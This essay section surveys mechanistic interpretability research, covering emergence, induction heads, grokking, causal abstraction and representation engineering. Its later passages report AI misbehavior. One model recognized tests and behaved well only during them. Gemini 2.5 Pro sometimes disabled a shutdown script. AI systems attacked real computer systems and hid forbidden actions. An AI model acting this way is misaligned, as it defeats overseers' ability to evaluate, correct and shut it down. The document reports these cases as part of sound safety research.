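Some jumps remain under continuous measures. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models and compared them by their loss, the average error in predicting the next token. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, models of every size scored no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. The threshold also appeared when they measured the probability a model assigned to the correct answer, which is a continuous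 measure. They saw a similar threshold in grade-school math problems but did not test it with a continuous measure.

It is less clear what the models gained at the threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) attributes jumps on MMLU largely to learning the multiple-choice format. If so, a model might know a good deal of history and law before it can answer multiple-choice questions about them.

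Zhao and colleagues also trained hundreds of small networks of various sizes. Networks of the same size differed only in their random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the training data. They were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into one group that succeeded and one that failed. The groups remained distinct under a continuous measure of error, so the difference between them is real. But the share of successful runs rose gradually as the networks grew, so no single size marks the point where the ability appears. Researchers usually train only one model of each size, so their graphs can show a jump when one model happens to fail and the next larger one happens to succeed.

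Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* that, for some simple tasks, such as continuing a repeated sequence of numbers, the successful networks had learned a few attention patterns that the others lacked. Attention patterns determine how much each token draws on every other token. The researchers studied Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The probability of the right next token stayed very low and then shot up between two consecutive copies. They took the patterns of up to 16 attention heads from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one without changing its weights. This recovered most of the ability, which showed that the earlier copy had been missing a few parts and already had the rest of the computation in place. All of these models had fewer than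 half a billion parameters, so the same may not hold for more sophisticated abilities in much larger ones.

### Induction heads

The best-known parts of this kind are induction heads, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 models. An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text: after A B … A, it promotes B. Suppose a story mentions "Ada Quill" and later reaches "Ada" again. The mechanism has two steps:

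1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token to the token after it, so the position of "Quill" now carries the information that "Ada" came before.
2. At the second "Ada", the induction head attends to positions that carry this information. It finds "Quill" and raises the probability that "Quill" comes next.

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never occurred together in training. It needs two heads in different layers, so an ordinary one-layer model cannot learn it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes another retrieval task that a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) cannot solve below a minimum number of layers, so the parts directly explain why a smaller model lacks the ability.

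Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads produce most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as the preceding text gets longer. They measured it by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. This measure improved sharply early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, just as induction heads formed. Because the timing alone was weak evidence, they also intervened on the models. Disabling the heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. When they changed the architecture to make the first step of the mechanism automatic, one-layer models acquired in-context learning that they otherwise never developed, and the sharp improvement came earlier in deeper models. They acknowledged that their evidence for large models was only correlational.

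Later work has narrowed the claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial sequence task. A 3-billion-parameter model also did much worse but stayed above chance, so something else was contributing. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to function vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task that a prompt's examples illustrate, such as giving the opposite of a word. These heads overlap little with induction heads. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure, because learning a task from a few examples is a narrower ability than predicting the 500th token better than the 50th. Induction heads remain a well-supported explanation of copying,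 but the case that they explain most in-context learning in large models is now weak.

An ability may appear suddenly even when the individual parts behind it change gradually. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a controlled experiment in which many attention heads gradually developed induction-like behavior. Their combined effect on performance was abrupt, but it could not be traced to a single head switching on.

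### Grokking

In grokking, a network learns its training examples early, fails on new ones for a long time, and then quite suddenly succeeds on them. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues worked out what happens during the delay. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 = 150, which leaves a remainder of 37.

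The network learned to do this with trigonometry. It represents each number a as a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It combines the two inputs using the standard identities:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then gives each possible answer c a score proportional to cos(w(a+b−c)). Going around the circle a whole number of times changes nothing, so 150 and 37 are the same point and the network doesn't need a separate step to compute the remainder.

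The score is highest when c is correct, but one circle can't reliably separate the correct answer from every other number. With k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbor scores 0.998. With k = 41, the neighbor scores −0.65, but the number 11 places away scores 0.998. Only the correct answer scores 1 on both circles, so when the network adds the scores from several values of k, the correct answer has clearly the highest total.

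Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could measure how much of it had formed at each earlier point in training. In one test, they kept only the network's trigonometric components and checked how well it did on new examples. Its performance in this test improved smoothly during the long plateau, while the full network still failed because memorized answers interfered with the new circuit. Training also penalized large weights, and when this penalty eventually removed the memorizing parts, test accuracy jumped. Barez and colleagues describe later work that explains grokking as a competition between circuits, in which training comes to favor the generalizing circuit because it needs smaller weights for the same result. This account correctly predicted that a network could lose the ability if it was trained further on too little data.

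The jump in grokking is more than an artifact of scoring, because the loss on new examples also falls sharply. But the mechanism behind it grows gradually, and researchers can track that growth if they know what to measure. To learn what to measure, they first had to dissect the finished network, which is much like the difficulty Anderson illustrated with the ammonia molecule. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes can warn of new abilities is retrospective, and that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings on grokking apply to the training of large language models.

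### Two algorithms for one task

Another network may add in a different way, as Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023). They called the algorithm above the clock because it adds angles as a clock hand does. Some of their networks used another algorithm, the pizza, which also places the two numbers on a circle but then takes the midpoint between them. The midpoint's direction from the center gives half the angle of the sum, and doubling it gives the answer.

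The pizza algorithm relies on the direction of the midpoint between two points on a circle, which is a faint signal when the points are nearly opposite. The midpoint lies 0.87 of the way from the center to the edge if the points are 60° apart, but only 0.09 of the way if they are 170° apart. Using several circles helps because two numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer together on another. Still, a pizza network's confidence depends on the difference between the two inputs, unlike a clock network's. Small changes in architecture or starting weights determined which algorithm a network learned, and some networks ran several imperfect versions at once.

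The clock and the pizza are an example of multiple realizability in a very simple setting, and they count against the hope in *Zoom In* that separately trained networks would contain similar circuits. How strongly they do so depends on the level of description. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that both are versions of one more abstract algorithm. Even if that is right, a researcher might still need to know which version a network uses to predict on which inputs its output will be uncertain.

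### What shows that a network carries out an algorithm?

Either algorithm could produce a correct answer, so evidence about which one the network uses has to come from its internals. Causal abstraction, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced for neural networks in 2021, is the most precise account of what that evidence should be. Under this account, an algorithm correctly describes a network if interventions on the algorithm's variables have the same effects as matching interventions on the network's activations. The variables can correspond to patterns across many neurons. Williams and colleagues therefore see the framework as a way to let high-level and low-level descriptions serve different purposes.

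Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher proposes that it first computes S = a + b and then S + c. The proposal includes a mapping from S to the activations that store it. To test the proposal, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and on (4, 5, 9), where S is 9. The researcher then repeats the first run with the activations for S copied from the second. If the proposal is right, the network should now compute 9 + 3 and answer 12. If it still answers 6, it does not use those activations for the sum, and if it answers 18, they contain the whole answer.

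One successful swap is weak evidence, because if the copied activations stored only c, the network would compute 1 + 2 + 9 and also answer 12. Taking the activations from (4, 5, 7) instead distinguishes the two possibilities, since copying S still gives 12 but copying c gives 10. Researchers therefore run many swaps and report how often the network gives the predicted output.

Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues raised a deeper objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025). They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, almost any network passes this test for almost any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. As long as the activations still distinguish every input, a flexible enough mapping can compute a + b itself, label the result S, and translate each change to S into activations that produce the required output. The mapping then performs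 the computation that the researcher credits to the network. They demonstrated this on language models with random weights, which could not work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a complicated mapping, these models still matched the algorithm for that task on 100 percent of swaps.

In philosophy, Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that under a loose enough mapping every ordinary physical object implements every finite computation. Critics commonly replied that the object would also have to behave correctly under conditions that did not occur. Causal abstraction already imposes that requirement through its swaps, so Sutter and colleagues show that the requirement is not enough on its own.

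The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping. Geiger and colleagues had often used linear mappings, which can only rotate the activation space and pick out directions in it. A linear mapping is much less able to perform the computation itself, but using one means assuming that networks store variables as directions, and Hewitt's steering experiments give some reason to be cautious about that assumption. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues also found in 2023 that linear methods can mislead, because swapping activations along a chosen direction sometimes works by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

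In a 2025 paper with Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard, Geiger tied the question of implementation to generalization and prediction. This is the more promising reply because researchers can check the mapping. They can fit it on some inputs and test it on others of a different kind, and they can run the same procedure on an untrained network, as Méloux and colleagues recommend for feature labels. The trigonometric account of modular addition has an advantage because the circles are visible in the weights, so the evidence for them does not depend on a fitted mapping.

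## Is it better to start from the whole network?

Nanda and colleagues had to reverse-engineer a one-layer network completely to learn how it adds two numbers, and nobody has done the same for a large language model. Top-down researchers try to do without such a complete analysis by reading and changing the patterns of activation that accompany concepts such as honesty. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan et al., 2023) named this approach and made a philosophical case for it.

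### Reading and changing a concept

To find a pattern for honesty, researchers run a chat model on the same text twice, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record the activations at the same token in both runs and subtract one set from the other, which cancels most of what the runs have in common, such as the subject of the text. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

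Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The method normally starts by subtracting the average from every point, which here would remove what the differences share. Reversing the sign of every second difference brings the average close to zero, so the shared part is kept and becomes the main source of variation. Zou and colleagues call the resulting direction, v, the reading vector.

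The dot product h·v measures how far a new activation h lies along v. In two dimensions, if v = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (3, 1), the score is 0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 1 = 3. To strengthen the concept, researchers add a multiple of v to the activation. Adding 2v gives (4.6, 2.2), which scores 5. To remove the concept, they subtract the part of h that lies along v:

h − (h·v)v = (3, 1) − 3 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, −0.8)

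The analysis finds an axis but doesn't show which end means "honest", so researchers still need a few labeled examples to identify that end and to choose the best layer.

The best-known early result used a similar method to read truthfulness. TruthfulQA is a set of questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions. Across three sizes of LLaMA-2-Chat, a model from 2023, accuracy averaged 32.3 percent under standard scoring, which takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Prompting the model to rate each answer's truthfulness raised the average to 47.2 percent. Reading vectors reached 56.8 to 60.7 percent, depending on the examples used to find them.

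Zou and colleagues concluded that the models were often dishonest, giving answers that they internally represented as false. This conclusion goes further than the results support. People often write down popular misconceptions, so a model trained to predict text may assign them a high probability without any judgment about their truth. Simply asking the model also produced more than half of the improvement, and for the middle-sized model, one of the reading vectors did slightly worse than asking.

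### How well do the directions work?

A direction can predict truthfulness without helping to produce the answer. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give a parallel from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity in many parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorize the object. Zou and colleagues recognized this problem and listed tests that would resolve it, including removing a pattern to see whether performance falls and restoring it to see whether performance recovers. Most of their experiments only measured correlations or changed activations along the direction.

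*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting concepts inside models and steering models toward them, compared these directions with the alternatives. Ordinary prompting worked best for steering. For detection, the best methods included simply taking the difference between average activations with and without the concept. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly rebutted this by showing that autoencoder features can steer almost as well as LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute. But they used supervision to select and label the features, and the main attraction of autoencoders was that they would find concepts without it.

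Prompting is less useful when the problem is the model's awareness of its situation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes such a case. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests fell to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well when it recognized one. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts and worked better than sparse autoencoder features.

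The top-down approach succeeded here in exposing a problem that the behavioral tests had missed. The 8 percent figure is less certain. Nanda and colleagues point out that subtracting a direction can have side effects, and Hewitt found in experiments that one direction can steer a model toward different tasks at different strengths.

### Arguments from brains, physics and missing layers

Zou and colleagues took their main philosophical distinction from David Barack and John Krakauer's *Two Views on the Cognitive Brain* (2021). The Sherringtonian view, named after the physiologist Charles Sherrington, explains cognition by connections between neurons. In the knee-jerk reflex, for example, a sensory neuron excites a motor neuron, which makes the muscle contract. The Hopfieldian view is named after the physicist John Hopfield, who described networks that store memories as stable patterns across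 all their neurons. It explains cognition by such patterns and by how activity moves from one to another. Zou and colleagues compare circuit research to the first view and representation engineering to the second, which they think is more promising for complex cognition.

The comparison exaggerates the difference. Bottom-up researchers also study patterns across many neurons, such as a sparse autoencoder's features, which are directions in activation space. Circuit researchers differ in that they then investigate how one representation produces the next. Zou and colleagues themselves say in an appendix that they want researchers to pursue both approaches.

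Neuroscience doesn't settle which level is right, either. Hu and colleagues cite work on the prefrontal cortex in which experimenters could still read information about a task from the population after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. They also cite image networks in which manipulating single units changed the output in understandable ways. They advise treating the choice of level as a hypothesis and testing it against the levels above and below.

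Anderson's essay doesn't settle whether to start from the whole network. It supports looking for concepts suited to the whole, but not assuming that "honesty" is such a concept for a given network. That requires evidence, just as chemists had evidence that sugar molecules are handed before they relied on the idea.

Zou and colleagues also argue that networks often keep working after researchers remove an entire layer, and that this is incompatible with explaining them purely by circuits. But each layer of a language model only adds its output to the residual stream. If researchers remove one layer of 80, the inputs to later layers change somewhat but still include what the other layers added. A circuit with redundant components would also keep working.

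An experiment on mice shows that robustness can have a mechanism. Hu and colleagues describe a region of motor cortex, present in both hemispheres, that prepares a movement during a delay. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, activity did not recover before the delay ended. Each side could evidently restore the other, which explains the recovery in terms of parts and their organization. Language models also compensate in part for disabled attention heads, by an amount that varies with the input. It is therefore risky to infer that a component does nothing from the fact that removing it has little effect, but this compensation doesn't show that there are no circuits to find.

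### The case against mechanistic interpretability

Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote *Representation Engineering*, and Laura Hiscott made a broader argument against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They begin with complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by following molecules, and psychologists don't explain a decision by adding up neurons. They argue that interpretability should also start from higher-level properties.

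Weather forecasting is an awkward example for them because forecasting models explain a storm by interacting parts. The models divide the atmosphere into boxes, each much larger than a molecule, and calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. Williams and colleagues reject the charge of reductionism on the same grounds, since a mechanism's parts don't have to be the smallest ones.

Hendrycks and Hiscott next point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, whereas a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If the model's behavior could be compressed into a paragraph, they suggest, engineers could have built a far simpler model. This is a persuasive argument against expecting one short explanation for everything a model does, but a much weaker one against explaining particular behaviors. For example, the trigonometric account of modular addition fits in a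 few lines, and a short program could replace that network. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, adds that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists still try to understand. That is a good reason to try, though complete access to a system doesn't guarantee that it has a short explanation.

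Compression also loses edge cases, and Hendrycks and Hiscott rightly point out that these are often the dangerous ones. But the objection applies at least as strongly to their own approach, because a single direction for honesty simplifies far more than a circuit with hundreds of features does. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. Both kinds of description need testing on unusual cases.

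Their last and strongest argument is the field's record. They cite a neuron in the language model BERT that seemed to respond to one clear pattern but responded to something else when researchers tried a different set of texts. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, and the components explained less once the format of the task changed slightly. Some of the other examples are less relevant. Saliency maps, for instance, highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered and don't divide the network into parts.

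Potts replies that interpretability has already improved AI systems, for example when the discovery of induction heads led to better designs for another type of language model. But he uses "interpretability" broadly, to include almost any careful analysis of how networks learn. On safety he concedes most of the point. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knew, neither step required circuit analysis. Potts wrote in August 2025 that he had no safety success story to offer. The Sonnet 4.5 audit may be one, but the method that worked was closer to the one Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend.

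### The radio and the microprocessor

Biologists and neuroscientists had already asked whether their own methods could explain a machine that engineers understand. In *Can a Biologist Fix a Radio?* (2002), the cell biologist Yuri Lazebnik imagined colleagues studying radios as they study cells. They sort the components by shape and color, remove them one at a time, and give a component a name such as "Most Important Component" if the music stops without it. The resulting catalog does not help them fix a radio whose components are all intact but badly tuned. Lazebnik wanted biologists to adopt a formal, quantitative language like the engineer's circuit diagram. A circuit diagram also explains a radio by its parts, so his essay is not an argument against that kind of explanation.

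Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording turned the joke into an experiment in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017). They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I, and treated three video games as its behaviors. They removed each of its roughly 3,500 transistors in turn and checked which games still ran. Nearly half of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. A few transistors were essential to only one game. These transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add binary digits, and the games depend on those jobs in different ways, but a careless analyst might have concluded that one of them was specific to Donkey Kong.

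Top-down methods did little better. Jonas and Kording looked for patterns in the activity of all the transistors together. They found some that matched the chip's clock and its signals for reading and writing memory, but these patterns did not reveal how the chip processes information.

Engineers understand the chip through its parts at several levels. Transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and memory registers, and these carry out a program's instructions. So the experiment counts against inferring a part's job from what happens when it is missing, but not against explanation by parts. Hu and colleagues draw the same distinction between causal relevance and causal role, and recommend stating what a component is supposed to do, then testing predictions specific to that job. The analogy gives bottom-up researchers only limited support, though, because people designed the chip in tidy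 modules and training does not require a neural network to have them.

### When is a simplified description true?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a high-level description can be more than a convenient fiction even if it leaves things out and is sometimes wrong. He tied the reality of a pattern to compression. Suppose a picture of black and white bars is made of 900 dots, and a faulty printer has reversed 9 of them at random. Recording every dot takes 900 bits. Recording the positions of the 9 errors, at 10 bits each, takes only 90 bits, plus a short rule for the bars. The bars are real even though the rule alone gets 1 percent of the dots wrong. If the printer had reversed each dot with a probability of one half, the rule would save nothing, and the picture would no longer contain bars.

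Dennett applied this to beliefs and desires. Taking what he called the intentional stance toward a system means predicting its behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. Someone playing against a chess computer can predict, without knowing anything about its program, that it will defend its queen. Such predictions sometimes fail, but they take very little effort, and on Dennett's view their success shows that the description picks out a real pattern in what the computer does.

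By this standard, "the model recognizes that it is being tested" can be a true description even if it has exceptions and nobody has traced a circuit. It has to be better than an equally simple rival at predicting cases that were not used to formulate it. But Dennett's test concerns patterns in behavior, and many different mechanisms could produce the same pattern, so researchers still need to intervene on a particular direction in activation space to show that it represents the recognition. The distribution of errors also matters, because they may not be random like a printer's. A description of a model as honest might be right 99 percent of the time and wrong mainly when the model is concealing something.

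### Why two leading teams changed their priorities

In their December 2025 post, Nanda and colleagues announced that DeepMind's team had moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI, measure progress on concrete tasks, and try the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they ended the investigation without examining its activations.

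Google DeepMind's team chose its approach partly because it wants its work to pay off within about ten years, and it particularly values results within two to five in case very powerful AI arrives early. Newer models also show behavior worth studying that older ones did not. The team had technical reasons too. Sparse autoencoders still left large errors, models compensated for interventions, and existing methods struggled with agents that act over many steps. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports in his introduction that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision probably dead because of technical and practical barriers. These are judgments about what has worked so far, and the team explicitly does not rule out that ambitious reverse-engineering could succeed.

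One commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what use their theories would be. Nanda and colleagues concede in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the most important insights may come from undirected research and that some researchers should pursue it, but they think too many already prefer it.

Anthropic's recent work mixes the two approaches. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July 2026, starts from a theory about the whole brain. According to global workspace theory, the brain's many specialized processes share a small amount of information through a common workspace, and people can report and reason with what is in it. The researchers looked for something similar in Claude using a method they call the Jacobian lens. They measured how a small change to the residual stream at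 a given layer affects the final layer, at the same token and later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. The result is a matrix J that translates an activation h into the words it tends to make the model say, now or later:

scores = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the vector, W converts it into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 was counting to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The model could still write fluently when these representations were suppressed, but it struggled with complex reasoning.

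The theory also predicted, surprisingly, that if a model reasons silently with representations of things it might say, training it to say different things should change how it reasons. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behavior also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely reversed the improvement. This result is much better evidence for a high-level description than a list of plausible words. However, the lens finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that picks up intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably.

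*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on December 3, 2026, describes a change at Anthropic similar to DeepMind's. The interpretability team had mainly worked toward fully understanding networks by decomposing them into parts. Over the previous year, it shifted toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward studying models at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, so reading its output may no longer reveal what it is doing. Another reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were representing when they did so.

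These reasons are about urgency. A company that has to explain an incident this month can't wait for a complete account of the network, even if one is possible. These reasons give Anthropic more cause to examine activations, and they would be just as urgent if every network turned out to be a tidy set of circuits.
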